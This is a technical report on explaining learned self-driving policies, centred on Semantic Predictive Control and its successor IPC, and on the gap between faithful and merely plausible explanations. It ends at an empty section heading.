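# Explaining Learned Driving Policies: Forecasts, Attributions and Other Post-hoc Explanations of What the Car Will Do

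## Learned driving policies and what it means to explain one

A driving policy is a rule that maps what a car observes to an action, such as a steering angle or a throttle setting. In a learned policy, the rule is a neural network that engineers train instead of writing the rule by hand. Older self-driving software divides the work among separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control, and an engineer can inspect what each module passes to the next. Learned systems merge some or all of these steps. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace the approach from ALVINN, an early network that turned road images into steering commands, to current systems that keep much of the internal structure but train all of it toward the final driving plan. Except for recent models that also generate text, these systems output a path or a control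 command without an explanation.

*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation as information that intelligibly presents a reason, or part of a reason, for an outcome. Much of the difficulty of explaining learned policies arises because an explanation can meet this definition without giving the true reason.

A single traffic scene can illustrate most of the ideas. A car travels at 10 metres per second toward a crossing 30 metres away, where a pedestrian waits at the kerb. The policy must either maintain the car's speed or brake.

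### Training by reward

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. At each time step $t$, the world is in a state $s_t$, which includes the position and speed of the car and the pedestrian. The policy $\pi$ selects an action $a_t$, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives a numerical reward $r$. The car usually sees only part of the state, through an observation such as a camera image. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists collisions, leaving the road, time to collision, progress and smoothness among the properties that designers convert into rewards.

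The quantity to maximise is the discounted return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less. In the notation of Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, it is

$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r(s_i, a_i),$$

where $T$ is the last time step and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return from the start, $J = \mathbb{E}[R_1]$. Many algorithms also learn a value function, the agent's estimate of the total future reward from a state, $V^{\pi}(s)$, or from an action taken in that state:

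$$Q^{\pi}(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\,[R_t \mid s_t, a_t].$$

Here the car takes action $a_t$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Q-learning, for which Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard rule, corrects the estimate after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big).$$

The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which combines the reward just received with the value of the best action in the next state $s'$. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one.

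An invented example shows what goes into such a value. Suppose the reward is 1 for each second at full speed, 0.4 for each second of braking and −100 for hitting the pedestrian, with $\gamma$ set to 0.9 and the sum taken over five seconds. Keeping speed then earns about 4.10 if nothing goes wrong, and braking earns 1.64. A collision would happen in the fourth second, so discounting reduces its penalty to 72.9. If $p$ is the probability that the pedestrian steps out and the car hits them, then $Q(\text{keep}) = 4.10 - 72.9p$, ignoring any progress lost after the crash. Braking becomes the better action once $p$ passes roughly 3.4 per cent. At 5 per cent, the values are 0.45 for keeping speed and 1.64 for braking, so the car brakes. An engineer can tell from those two values which action the agent rates higher, but not that a pedestrian lowered the rating for keeping speed, because a red light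 could produce the same values.

### Training by imitation

Imitation learning needs no reward. Engineers record an expert driver, collect pairs of observations $o_i$ and actions $a_i$, and choose the network's weights $\theta$ so that its output $F(o_i;\theta)$ comes close to what the expert did:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \ell\big(F(o_i;\theta),\, a_i\big).$$

Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, used the squared error in steering plus a weighted squared error in acceleration as the loss $\ell$. They also pointed out an assumption behind the formula, that the observation fully accounts for the expert's action. This assumption fails at a junction, where the same camera image can precede a left or right turn depending on where the driver wants to go, so they gave the network a navigation command as an extra input.

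When a driver brakes at a crossing, the training data record an image and a pedal position, but not whether she braked for a pedestrian, for a car ahead or because she had reached her destination. The training objective also does not require the network to estimate the chance of a collision. An explanation that the resulting policy brakes because it predicted a crash may therefore fit the human driver but correspond to nothing in the network.

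Imitation also has a practical weakness. Good drivers rarely leave their lane, so their recordings contain few examples of how to get back into it. Codevilla and colleagues therefore added slowly varying noise to the steering during data collection and trained on the driver's corrections. Newer systems often train in two stages. Yang and colleagues describe policies that first imitate and are then refined, for instance through a stronger teacher, comparisons between preferred and rejected paths, or reinforcement learning. Guan and colleagues judge that reinforcement learning has been less dominant than imitation in end-to-end driving. The training method matters for explanation because a policy trained purely by imitation may have no value function to inspect.

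### Planning by forecast

Model predictive control moves part of the decision from training to driving time. The controller generates several sequences of actions over a short horizon, uses a model to forecast what would follow from each, and scores the results. It executes only the first action of the best sequence, then takes a fresh observation and plans again, which limits how far it relies on any one forecast. At the crossing, it might compare three seconds at constant speed with three seconds of braking, brake for a fraction of a second, then repeat the comparison with the pedestrian's new position. An action-conditioned forecast is a prediction of future scenes or events given a proposed sequence of actions, and a world model is a learned network that makes such forecasts. Semantic Predictive Control, a driving agent from 2019, builds on this scheme. Some current systems do something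 similar without a full planner. Yang and colleagues describe methods in which a fixed policy generates candidate paths and a separate scorer selects one.

### Recorded driving and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the cheapest way to test a policy, researchers feed it recorded sensor data and compare its output with the recorded driver's path. Even if the policy would have braked too late at a crossing, the next frame still shows the road from the recorded car's position. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions determine its next input, so a small drift toward the kerb can grow until the car leaves the road.

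Systems that do well on recordings do not reliably drive well in closed loop. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for seven driving systems. UniAD stayed closest to the recorded path but had the second-worst closed-loop driving score, 37.7. Hydra-NeXt strayed further from the recorded path and scored 65.9. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between path error and driving score across the seven systems. Applying the usual formula to the pairs in their table gives about −0.14. With so few systems, neither figure differs reliably from zero.

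A better open-loop measure narrows the gap with closed-loop results. NAVSIM, a benchmark that checks a single four-second path for collisions, road boundaries and progress, ranked eight systems in nearly the same order as the closed-loop test, with a correlation of 0.90. One exception was SafeDrive, which had the best safety scores of the eight and came third on NAVSIM but fell to fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for driving too slowly. A policy that stops for every person near a kerb could show the same pattern.

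In closed-loop simulation, algorithms usually control the other road users, who may behave unrealistically as a result. The benchmark *DriveE2E* (2025) instead replays real trajectories for everyone else while the tested car moves freely. The replayed road users can't react to the car, so a pedestrian who stepped out in the recording will do so whether or not the car slows down.

These limits also apply to explanations. Researchers who test an explanation method only on recorded frames learn how it performs in situations the recorded driver got into. The policy's own mistakes may lead the car into other situations, which are often the ones an investigator wants explained.

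### Kinds of explanation

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a policy after training. An attribution, for example, scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to an output. Laid over a camera image, these scores form a heat map called a saliency map. A surrogate is a simpler model, such as a decision tree, that learns to copy the policy's actions. A counterfactual compares what happened with what the policy would have done, or what would have followed, if one thing had been different.

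A built-in explanation is something readable that the agent computes as part of its normal operation, such as the score a planner gives each candidate path. It can also be a picture. Semantic segmentation labels every pixel by class, such as road, car or pedestrian, and some agents produce a decoded map, a picture of the scene made from the network's internal features. Such a picture does not necessarily affect the steering. A network can send the same internal features down two branches, one to the map and one to the controls, so an error on the map need not appear in the action.

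Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one decision, such as braking at a particular crossing, while a global one describes how the policy behaves in general. When Atakishiyev and colleagues reviewed vision-based methods for end-to-end driving, they could name only one example of a global explanation.

The most important distinction for judging any of these methods is between faithful and plausible explanations. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the action and plausible if people find it convincing, and it can be either without being the other. Saulières cites a framework for evaluating explanations that draws nearly the same distinction, using "fidelity" for the match to the model's decision process and "persuasibility" for user satisfaction. "The car braked for the pedestrian" is highly plausible at a crossing, but it is unfaithful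 if the network responded to the painted stripes and would have braked at an empty crossing too. Driving data make this error easy to miss. Omeiza and colleagues note that most datasets contain video of the surroundings but no record of the vehicle's internal state, and they doubt how faithful explanation methods built on such data can be.

### Three questions about the car at the crossing

Suppose a car brakes and a passenger asks why. The answer "because of the pedestrian" names an input, while "because a collision was likely" names an expected outcome. But the passenger may really want to know whether the car will brake the next time somebody stands at a kerb. Explanations of driving tend to conflate inputs, expected outcomes and predictions of future behaviour, although each needs its own evidence.

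An investigator has to change a policy's inputs to find out which ones mattered. The pedestrian, the stripes and the brake lights of a car ahead often appear together, so watching the policy drive will not separate their effects, but removing one while leaving the rest alone can. Atakishiyev and colleagues reproduce an example in which deleting a pedestrian from the image changes a driving model's output from "Stop" to "Go". This shows that the output depended on that part of the image, provided the editing left no traces that could themselves have affected the output. What the network computed from those pixels remains unknown, so the result is not evidence that it forecast a crash.

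An agent can be said to expect an outcome only if it calculates something about the future, such as a value or a forecast scene, and uses it to choose an action. The investigator needs to find that quantity and show that changing it changes the agent's choice. A simulation run afterwards, in which the car keeps its speed and hits the pedestrian, shows what would have happened but not whether the agent anticipated it. If the agent braked because it wrongly forecast that the pedestrian would step out, an explanation that reports this forecast is still faithful.

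Testing a claim about what the car will do next requires stating predictions in advance and comparing them with the policy's behaviour over many scenes, preferably in closed loop. A rule such as "it brakes whenever a person stands within two metres of the kerb" might pass that test without matching anything inside the network. Conversely, an investigator could prove that the pedestrian mattered in one scene and still not know whether the car will brake for a cyclist, or at night. An action-conditioned forecast describes what would follow if the car braked and if it did not, but predicting the action also requires knowing how the agent ranks those two outcomes.

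### How surveys classify the methods

Reviewers have not agreed on one scheme for classifying explanations of driving. Omeiza and colleagues sort them partly by the query they answer, with separate entries for "why", "why not" and "what if", and partly by scope, style, audience and the part of the driving system concerned. Atakishiyev and colleagues first divide methods into post-hoc and intrinsic. Their intrinsic methods are close to what this report calls built-in.

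Saulières provides the most extensive recent review of explainable reinforcement learning, covering more than 250 papers published up to 2024, in driving and many other tasks. He sorts them first by what they explain, and counts 176 works on whole policies, 90 on single actions and 13 on sequences of actions. Two groups of the works on single actions fit the questions about the crossing. In 54 works the explanation gives the importance of input features, and in 31 it gives expected outcomes, such as future states or rewards. Semantic Predictive Control belongs to the second group because its forecast of the labelled scene serves as the explanation. The scheme has no separate category for predicting what an agent will do next. The closest methods are among those for whole policies, which include summaries of an agent's behaviour and 34 works that build a surrogate of the policy.

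The review also indicates how often researchers check their explanations. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within explainable reinforcement learning, 55 compare their explanations with another method's, and 55 include a user study.

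## Semantic Predictive Control: choosing an action by forecasting its results

An agent that plans by forecasting predicts what would follow each action it considers, which a plain steering network does not do. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2019) set out to make those predictions readable in *Semantic Predictive Control for Explainable and Efficient Policy Learning*. Their driving agent, Semantic Predictive Control (SPC), forecasts a class label for every pixel of future camera frames, along with events such as collisions. They offer the labelled frames as "a visual explanation of policy decisions".

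Such a frame shows roughly what the agent expects to happen. It may still not be the reason for the action, because the agent also forecasts collisions and speed as separate numbers and could choose by those alone. *Instance-Aware Predictive Navigation in Multi-Agent Environments* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a successor that shares one author with the SPC paper, helps to settle the matter by giving the rules by which its own agent scores forecasts.

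### From a camera image to a forecast

SPC has four modules. The first turns the colour image from the car's camera into features, which are grids of numbers that the network learns to compute from the pixels. It computes these grids at several resolutions, where coarse grids summarise large regions such as the road ahead and fine grids preserve small objects such as a distant pedestrian.

The second module combines these features with a proposed action and predicts the features of the next moment. An action consists of only a few numbers, so the network copies them to every position of the grid and stacks the copies on the features as extra layers. For full braking with the wheels straight, the braking layer might hold −1 everywhere and the steering layer 0. The module then combines its prediction with the next proposed action to predict the moment after that, so an early error carries over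 into every later step.

According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 survey by Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, the third module decodes the predicted features into a semantic segmentation of the scene and a set of driving signals. These signals include collision, leaving the road and speed.

At the crossing, the agent could run the same camera image through these modules twice, once with three moments of constant speed and once with three of braking. The painted stripes should approach faster in the first series of predicted pictures than in the second. If the network has learned to ignore the action, the two series will look alike and the comparison will be useless. *Does the Action Matter?* (Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo, 2026) tests similar forecasters for this fault by swapping the actions.

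The agent cannot forecast every possible sequence of actions. If steering and throttle had only five settings each, there would be 25 actions per step and about 95 trillion sequences of ten steps. The fourth module, the guidance network, reduces the search by estimating which actions are worth trying. The agent samples from those estimates and forecasts only the sampled sequences. This saves computation but limits what the agent can explain, because it has no forecast for actions it didn't sample.

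Both SPC and its successor forecast ten frames ahead, which is one second at the 10 frames per second that Cao and colleagues used in their main simulator. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 10 metres in that time, so a forecast made 30 metres from the crossing does not reach the pedestrian. The collision can first appear in a forecast when the car is about 10 metres away. With firm braking, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 7 metres to stop, so it can just avoid the collision. At 20 metres per second it would need about 29 metres, and the forecast would cover only 20. If the agent driving at 10 metres per second slowed down more than about 10 metres before the crossing, a forecast crash could not be the reason. The guidance network might instead have learned to propose gentler speeds near crossings.

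### Learning from labelled pixels

The labelled pictures were meant to help train the network as well as inform people. A driving agent learns slowly from rewards, because it receives a single number at each moment and crashes are rare. A segmentation provides a correct label for every pixel, so one frame at 256 by 256 pixels, the window size in the published launch command for the simulator, supplies 65,536 labels. To predict them, the network has to learn features that separate road from pavement and cars from buildings, and the event forecasts can use the same features.

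Pan and colleagues claim that SPC can earn more total reward and learn from less data than existing model-based reinforcement learning methods, which learn to predict the results of actions. They tested it in several simulated environments, and the published code supports CARLA, an open-source driving simulator; TORCS, a car-racing simulator; and Grand Theft Auto V (GTA V), a commercial video game. They also claim that SPC provides "clear explanations for the policy's behavior". Reward curves can support the claim about efficiency, but they cannot show that anyone understood the agent better or that their understanding was correct.

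The successor, Instance-Aware Predictive Control (IPC), describes in more detail how such an agent learns. The agent trains while it drives, storing its experience in a buffer of 20,000 entries and updating its networks from batches of 16. At first it explores at every step, and the exploration rate then falls steadily to zero over 100,000 steps. An episode ends when the car has collided 20 times, has stayed off the road or stuck for 30 steps in a row, or has driven for 1,000 steps.

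Allowing twenty collisions is generous, but the agent needs accidents in its data to learn to forecast them. Expert recordings contain few, which is also why Cao and colleagues object to pure imitation. Their guidance network instead imitates the agent's own better episodes, those with a reward above 200 and in the top 10 per cent.

The forecasting network learns by comparing its predictions with what the simulator recorded. Its visual part minimises

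$$\mathcal{L}_D = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(w_t\,\mathcal{L}_d + \mathcal{L}_g\right),$$

where $T$ is the number of forecast steps. The term $\mathcal{L}_g$ penalises wrong pixel labels and $\mathcal{L}_d$ penalises wrong locations of other vehicles. The weight $w_t$ is 2 or 1, depending on the number of vehicles present, and always 2 at the first step. Cao and colleagues use it to emphasise changes between neighbouring frames. The equation has no term for the probability of a collision or of leaving the road, so it describes how the agent learns to draw the future and not how it learns to judge the danger in it.

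CARLA can supply the correct labels because it generates the scene itself. GTA V does not provide labels, so Cao and colleagues trained a separate recognition network, Mask R-CNN, on an existing dataset and used its output instead. Forecasts in GTA V can therefore reproduce Mask R-CNN's errors.

### Several possible positions for another car

SPC forecasts a single future. This works acceptably in an empty town, where the next view depends mainly on the car's own actions. In traffic, the same situation can develop in several ways. Another car waiting at a junction may pull out or stay, so a network that predicts only one outcome will often be wrong.

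Besides the segmentation, IPC predicts a set of boxes in the image where another vehicle might be. Each box has four coordinates, a confidence $c$ that a vehicle will be there, and a probability $\phi$ that the agent's own car will collide with it. The boxes can show alternative positions for the same vehicle, so one waiting car can produce two boxes, one in the junction and one behind the line.

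The agent learns these alternatives over many episodes. Each episode shows only one continuation, but similar situations end differently across episodes. Other vehicles in the simulator follow programmed policies with some randomness, and IPC has no access to those policies.

The forecast for one moment is a triplet $(\mathbf{o}, G, P)$. The visual part, $\mathbf{o}$, contains the segmentation and the vehicle locations. $G$ contains the forecasts for the whole scene, which are the probabilities of leaving the road, leaving the lane and colliding with anything, plus the expected speed. $P$ contains the collision probability for each box.

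### How the agent scores its options

At each step, IPC samples 20 sequences of steering and throttle values with help from the guidance network. It forecasts the results of each and then selects in two stages. The first stage uses only the scene forecasts $G$ and adds up a cost over the coming steps:

$$C_{\text{scene}} = \sum_{i=1}^{T+1} \alpha_i\, C_g(G^*_{t+i}), \qquad \alpha_i = \max\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2^i}, \tfrac{1}{8}\right).$$

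Here $G^*_{t+i}$ is the forecast for $i$ steps ahead. The weights $\alpha_i$ are 1/2 for the first step, 1/4 for the second and 1/8 for every later one. Each of the first two steps therefore counts more than any later step, but over ten steps the last eight together outweigh the first two.

The cost of one step combines three kinds of accident:

$$C_g = C_p(p_{\text{off-road}}) + C_p(p_{\text{collision}}) + 0.2\,C_p(p_{\text{off-lane}}),$$

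$$C_p(x) = -v\,(1-x) + v_m\,x.$$

In the second line, $x$ is the probability of an accident, $v$ is the forecast speed and $v_m$ is the maximum speed allowed. If an accident is certain, $C_p$ equals $v_m$. If it is impossible, $C_p$ equals $-v$, so a faster car has a lower cost. Leaving the lane counts for a fifth as much as the other two accidents.

Substituting the second line into the first gives a form that is easier to read:

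$$C_g = -2.2\,v + (v + v_m)\left(p_{\text{off-road}} + p_{\text{collision}} + 0.2\,p_{\text{off-lane}}\right).$$

The first term is the benefit of speed and the second is the price of risk, which itself rises with speed.

The agent keeps the five sequences with the lowest scene cost. In the second stage it ranks those five by the danger from individual vehicles:

$$C_{\text{instance}} = \sum_{i=1}^{T+1} \alpha_i \sum_{d=1}^{D} \phi_{t+i,d}\; c_{t+i,d}.$$

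The inner sum runs over the $D$ vehicle positions whose confidence exceeds a threshold. Suppose one surviving sequence leads to two possible positions of a waiting car. The first has confidence 0.8 and collision probability 0.3, and the second has confidence 0.4 and collision probability 0.6. Each adds 0.24 to the sum, so a less likely position with a higher chance of a crash can count as much as a more likely position with a lower chance.

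This last equation does not include speed, so IPC chooses whichever of the five remaining sequences has the least danger from other vehicles, however slow it is. Cao and colleagues chose this order because the forecasts for individual vehicles are noisy, and they wanted to use them only after removing the worst options with the scene forecasts.

### The car at the crossing, in numbers

The example below applies the cost equation to the pedestrian at the kerb, using invented numbers for a single future step and a maximum speed of 10.

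| Option | Speed | Off-road | Off-lane | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 8 | 0.02 | 0.10 | $p$ |
| Brake | 4 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

If the car keeps its speed, the cost is

$$C_g(\text{keep}) = -2.2 \times 8 + 18\,(0.02 + p + 0.02) = -16.88 + 18p.$$

If it brakes, the cost is

$$C_g(\text{brake}) = -2.2 \times 4 + 14\,(0.02 + 0.02 + 0.02) = -7.96.$$

Braking has the lower cost only when $18p$ exceeds 8.92, that is, when $p$ is above about 0.50. At a forecast collision probability of 30 per cent, keeping speed has a cost of −11.48 and still ranks ahead of braking. In the similar earlier example with a value function, the agent braked once the risk passed 3.4 per cent. The designer had set a penalty of 100 for hitting the pedestrian in that example, whereas here a collision that is certain adds only as much to the cost as some lost speed.

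With $p$ at 0.30, the pedestrian is most likely to stay on the kerb, so a picture that labels each pixel with its most probable class would probably show an empty crossing. An engineer looking at it would conclude that the agent had forecast no danger, and would try to improve the pedestrian forecast. The numbers would show that the agent had forecast considerable danger and accepted it in exchange for speed, in which case the engineer would change the cost function instead.

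The ranking also depends on which alternatives the agent sampled. Suppose that a gentler braking sequence, with speed 6, has the same small risks as the harder one. Its cost is −12.24, and the agent prefers it to keeping speed once $p$ exceeds about 0.26. At a risk of 30 per cent, the agent would therefore slow down if the sample included this sequence, but would keep going if it contained only full braking and constant speed. A complete answer to "why did the car not slow down?" may be that the agent never considered slowing down by that amount.

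The second stage compares only the risks of collision with other vehicles. The pedestrian at the kerb can influence the first stage through the general collision probability, but the final choice among the five remaining sequences depends on the nearby cars. If braking and keeping speed are both among them, another vehicle's course could decide between the two, in either direction. The threshold of 0.50 therefore describes how the first stage ranks the two options and does not by itself predict what the car will do.

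### What the successor achieved on the road

Cao and colleagues tested IPC in two CARLA towns, with either 32 or 64 other vehicles in each. They compared it with two methods that turn images directly into controls (DDPG and SAC), a predictive controller without a visual forecast (GCG), a method that starts with imitation learning and then improves by reinforcement learning (CIRL), and SPC. IPC earned the highest reward of these methods in all four settings. More traffic lowered the reward of every method, including CARLA's expert driver.

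The reward, taken from the SPC paper, gives the agent its speed divided by 15 on each step and subtracts 2 points for a collision, 1 point for being off the road and 0.2 points for being out of its lane. The driving statistics from the first town, with events counted per 100 steps, compare the two forecasting agents more concretely.

| Agent and traffic | Average speed | Collisions | Collisions with vehicles | Off-road |
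|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPC, 32 vehicles | 10.22 | 1.23 | 1.07 | 1.12 |
| SPC, 32 vehicles | 8.79 | 3.02 | 2.79 | 2.23 |
| IPC, 64 vehicles | 9.32 | 2.53 | 2.23 | 1.45 |
| SPC, 64 vehicles | 8.03 | 4.12 | 3.98 | 2.38 |

IPC crashed less often even though it drove faster. Putting the figures for 32 vehicles into the reward formula gives IPC an advantage of about 0.14 per step, not counting lane departures, which the statistics omit. Roughly two-thirds of that advantage comes from higher speed and one-third from fewer accidents, a split that cannot be seen from the reward curves alone.

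Neither agent drove well by human standards. At ten steps per second, 1.23 collisions per 100 steps is about one every eight seconds, although a single prolonged contact may count more than once.

Two ablations, in which the researchers removed one component and trained again, suggest which parts of the design helped. Without the forecasts for individual vehicles, the reward rose more slowly during training. When the researchers merged the two stages of selection into one, the agent performed worse. With 32 vehicles, expert demonstrations for the guidance network added little to what the agent learned from its own good episodes, but with 64 they helped much more. None of these experiments removed the segmentation, so they don't measure its separate contribution to driving.

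In GTA V, IPC again beat DDPG, GCG and SPC. Both forecasting agents performed nearly as well as a person who had never played the game, and IPC was steadier. Cao and colleagues also applied the agent trained in CARLA to recorded street video from the BDD100K dataset. They report that it chose reasonable actions in some scenes but often failed. The test was open-loop, so it shows only what the agent would have attempted.

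### How accurate the forecasts were

A wrong forecast can still explain an action faithfully, but its accuracy matters when a person reads it as information about the road.

Cao and colleagues report that IPC predicts safety-related events with over 95 per cent accuracy. Their detailed results support this for both collisions and lane departures only in the first three steps. IPC's collision accuracy falls from 97.34 per cent one step ahead to 95.81 at ten steps, compared with 96.12 and 94.37 for SPC. Its lane-departure accuracy drops below 95 per cent at the fourth step and reaches 92.61 at the tenth.

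These percentages are less impressive than they look, because accidents are rare. If collisions occur on 1.23 of every 100 steps, a program that always predicts "no collision" is right 98.77 per cent of the time. For SPC's driving, the same prediction would be right 96.98 per cent of the time. Both figures are higher than the trained networks' accuracy. The comparison is rough, since the forecasts may have been tested on a different mixture of situations from the driving statistics, but it shows that overall accuracy is a poor measure here. It would be more informative to report how many of the actual collisions the agent foresaw and how many of its warnings were false.

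IPC may have forecast more accurately than SPC partly because it drove into situations that were easier to predict. Cao and colleagues point out that an accident can put a car in situations it would not have predicted, so an agent that avoids accidents forecasts more accurately. To compare the forecasters alone, researchers would have to give both the same recorded situations and the same actions.

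More seriously, the segmentation predicts other vehicles poorly. In a town without other cars, IPC labelled 96.50 per cent of pixels correctly one step (a tenth of a second) ahead and 94.70 per cent at ten steps. With 32 vehicles, the figures were 94.52 and 89.53 per cent. These figures mostly reflect large, static surfaces, which make up most of the pixels in a street scene. For vehicles, accuracy was only 48.67 per cent at the first step and 38.27 per cent at the tenth.

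Cao and colleagues conclude from this result that semantic prediction is not enough to drive in traffic, so they add the boxes. The result also weakens the segmentation as an explanation, because a viewer who wants to know why the car slowed down in traffic would look first at the other vehicles, where the segmentation is least reliable.

### Which forecast selects the action

IPC's scoring rules use only some of its forecasts. The first stage uses the three accident probabilities and the speed, and the second uses the collision probability and confidence of each vehicle box. Neither uses the segmentation. Cao and colleagues describe the same division in the caption of their system diagram, which says that event prediction guides the choice of action and the predicted visual structure explains it.

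The picture and the reason for the action therefore come from separate branches of one network. They will often agree because they share the same predicted features, but the scoring rules don't require them to. The picture could show a clear road while the collision probability was 0.7, and the agent would brake.

The description of the architecture suggests that the event layers take the shared features as input, not the finished segmentation image. If so, an engineer could delete the final segmentation layer from a fully trained agent, and the agent would still rank actions the same way and drive exactly as before. It would lose its visual explanation but no part of its decision process. Deleting the collision output, however, would change the ranking.

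During training, the segmentation labels shaped the features that the event forecasts now rely on, so an agent trained without them would probably have different features and might drive differently. This influence explains how the agent acquired its abilities, but it does not mean that a particular forecast picture caused the car to brake on a particular occasion.

A display of the boxes with their confidence and collision probabilities would show quantities that the second stage uses directly. It would still omit the first stage, in which the agent discarded 15 of the 20 options and weighed speed against risk.

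The evidence for the 2019 system is less direct. Its third module also produces both a segmentation and driving signals from the same features, but neither the description that accompanies the code nor the survey by Atakishiyev and colleagues specifies which of these outputs enters the score. The reward that Cao and colleagues adopted from SPC depends on speed and accidents, not on the picture, so an agent planning for it needs the driving signals but not the decoded segmentation. SPC therefore probably also scores actions using the driving signals and not the segmentation, although a reward used for evaluation does not prove which rule the planner applies.

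The most faithful short explanation of why IPC chose an action would be a comparison of costs. For the crossing, it might read: "Keeping speed had a 60 per cent chance of a collision and a cost of −6.08. Braking had a 2 per cent chance and a cost of −7.96." This gives the forecasts that mattered and how the agent weighed them. It does not explain why the network estimated the collision probability at 60 per cent, or whether the pedestrian, the painted stripes or something else in the image raised it.

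### A plan that lasts one step

According to the description of IPC, the code published by the SysCV group, it follows the usual pattern of model predictive control and executes only the current step of the action sequence it selects. A ten-step forecast therefore does not commit the car to a course of action for the next second.

Suppose the best-scoring sequence at the crossing is to keep speed for three steps and then brake. After the car has kept its speed for one step, the pedestrian may have turned away, or the new sample may contain no sequence that brakes at the right moment. The agent may then choose to keep speed throughout. The first display correctly showed the best-scoring sequence at that moment, but someone who watched it would have wrongly expected the car to brake.

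Replanning lets the car respond to new information, but it limits how well the forecast predicts what the car will do next. Researchers could test this by recording each selected sequence and measuring how often the car later carries out the sequence's second, fifth or tenth action. Cao and colleagues instead measured whether the forecast events and pictures were correct.

Replanning also makes the forecasts harder to check on the road, because each one is conditional on a whole sequence of actions. If the agent forecasts a collision after ten steps at constant speed and then brakes at the second step, the absence of a collision does not refute the forecast. Rejected sequences usually have no outcome to check. In a simulator, researchers can return to the same state and force the car to carry out a rejected sequence to the end. They would have to repeat the run many times to check a stated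 probability, because the other drivers behave partly at random.

### Post-hoc or built-in

Atakishiyev and colleagues list SPC as an early example of explainable reinforcement learning, a field they describe as using "either intrinsically transparent or post-hoc explanations", but they do not specify which kind SPC provides. In their overview of studies, they classify its explanations as visual and intended for developers of autonomous vehicles. They write in a caption that SPC "predicts actions and provides visual explanations". That wording fits the guidance network, which estimates promising actions, but SPC's forecasts predict the results of actions the agent has already proposed.

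SPC and IPC offer built-in rather than post-hoc explanations, because the agent computes its forecasts before it acts, with networks that it needs in order to drive. SPC also belongs to Saulières's category of expected outcomes, which is compatible with this because the category concerns what an explanation contains, not when the agent produces it.

The label "built-in" is informative for IPC's accident probabilities and costs because they determine the ranking of the options, so an accurate report of them is faithful to that part of the decision. The label is less informative for the segmentation, which the agent produces as it drives but IPC's scoring rules do not use. An engineer could obtain a similar picture from an agent that never had one by freezing its network after training and fitting a new segmentation layer to its features. That picture would be post-hoc by definition, but like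 IPC's built-in segmentation, it would have no influence on the next action.

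## Readable maps decoded from later driving agents

Semantic Predictive Control probably produces its picture and its accident forecasts in separate branches, so the picture may not match the reason for an action. Several later agents instead decode the picture from the same latent state that their policy uses to choose actions. This state is a list of numbers, compressed from sensor data, that summarises what the car has observed so far. The decoded picture is usually a bird's-eye map, which shows the road, the car and other road users from above.

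Such a map shows what information the latent state contains, but neither the map nor a good driving score shows whether the policy acts on that information.

### A map trained alongside a reinforcement learner

Chen, Li and Tomizuka (2020), in *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent of this type in the CARLA simulator. The agent receives two images of only 64 by 64 pixels, one from a camera and one made from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. At each step, a filter network combines the images $x_{t+1}$ with the previous latent state $z_t$ and the last action $a_t$ to compute the next state $z_{t+1}$. One network outputs the controls from that state, and another outputs the map $m$.

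The latent model and the policy learn at the same time. Leaving out a term for the first state, the model maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_t \log p(x_t|z_t) + \sum_t \log p(m_t|z_t) - \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_{t+1}|z_t,x_{t+1},a_t)\,\|\,p(z_{t+1}|z_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

The first term rewards the model for reconstructing its sensor images, and the second for reproducing the correct map, which the simulator supplies during training. The third penalises the distance between the state the filter infers once the new images arrive and the state the model predicted beforehand. The policy learns through soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping actions somewhat random. After training, the agent draws the map from its sensors alone. The latent model can forecast future states, but the policy does not compare these forecasts before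 acting.

Chen and colleagues compared this agent with the standard algorithms DQN, DDPG, TD3 and SAC. The baselines had the same image-encoding networks and a memory of past inputs, but no decoders. In a simulated town with about 6 kilometres of road and 100 other vehicles, the latent-state agent earned much higher returns than any of the baselines, which barely learned to drive. The comparison with SAC is the most informative because both agents use the same learning rule and differ mainly in the latent model. The results are learning curves from 2020 based on the agent's own reward, so they cannot be compared with current benchmark scores.

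Chen and colleagues also trained a variant without maps, which learned only to reconstruct its sensor images. It beat all four baselines too, so the agent did not need a readable map to outperform them.

The decoded maps looked accurate. Over 10,000 frames, they differed from the correct maps by an average of 0.032, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. But as with the forecast pictures of Instance-Aware Predictive Control (IPC), the average mostly reflects large surfaces. A pedestrian who covers four of the 4,096 pixels can change a frame's score by at most 0.001, so a decoder could omit the pedestrian and barely change the reported accuracy.

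### When the map is wrong

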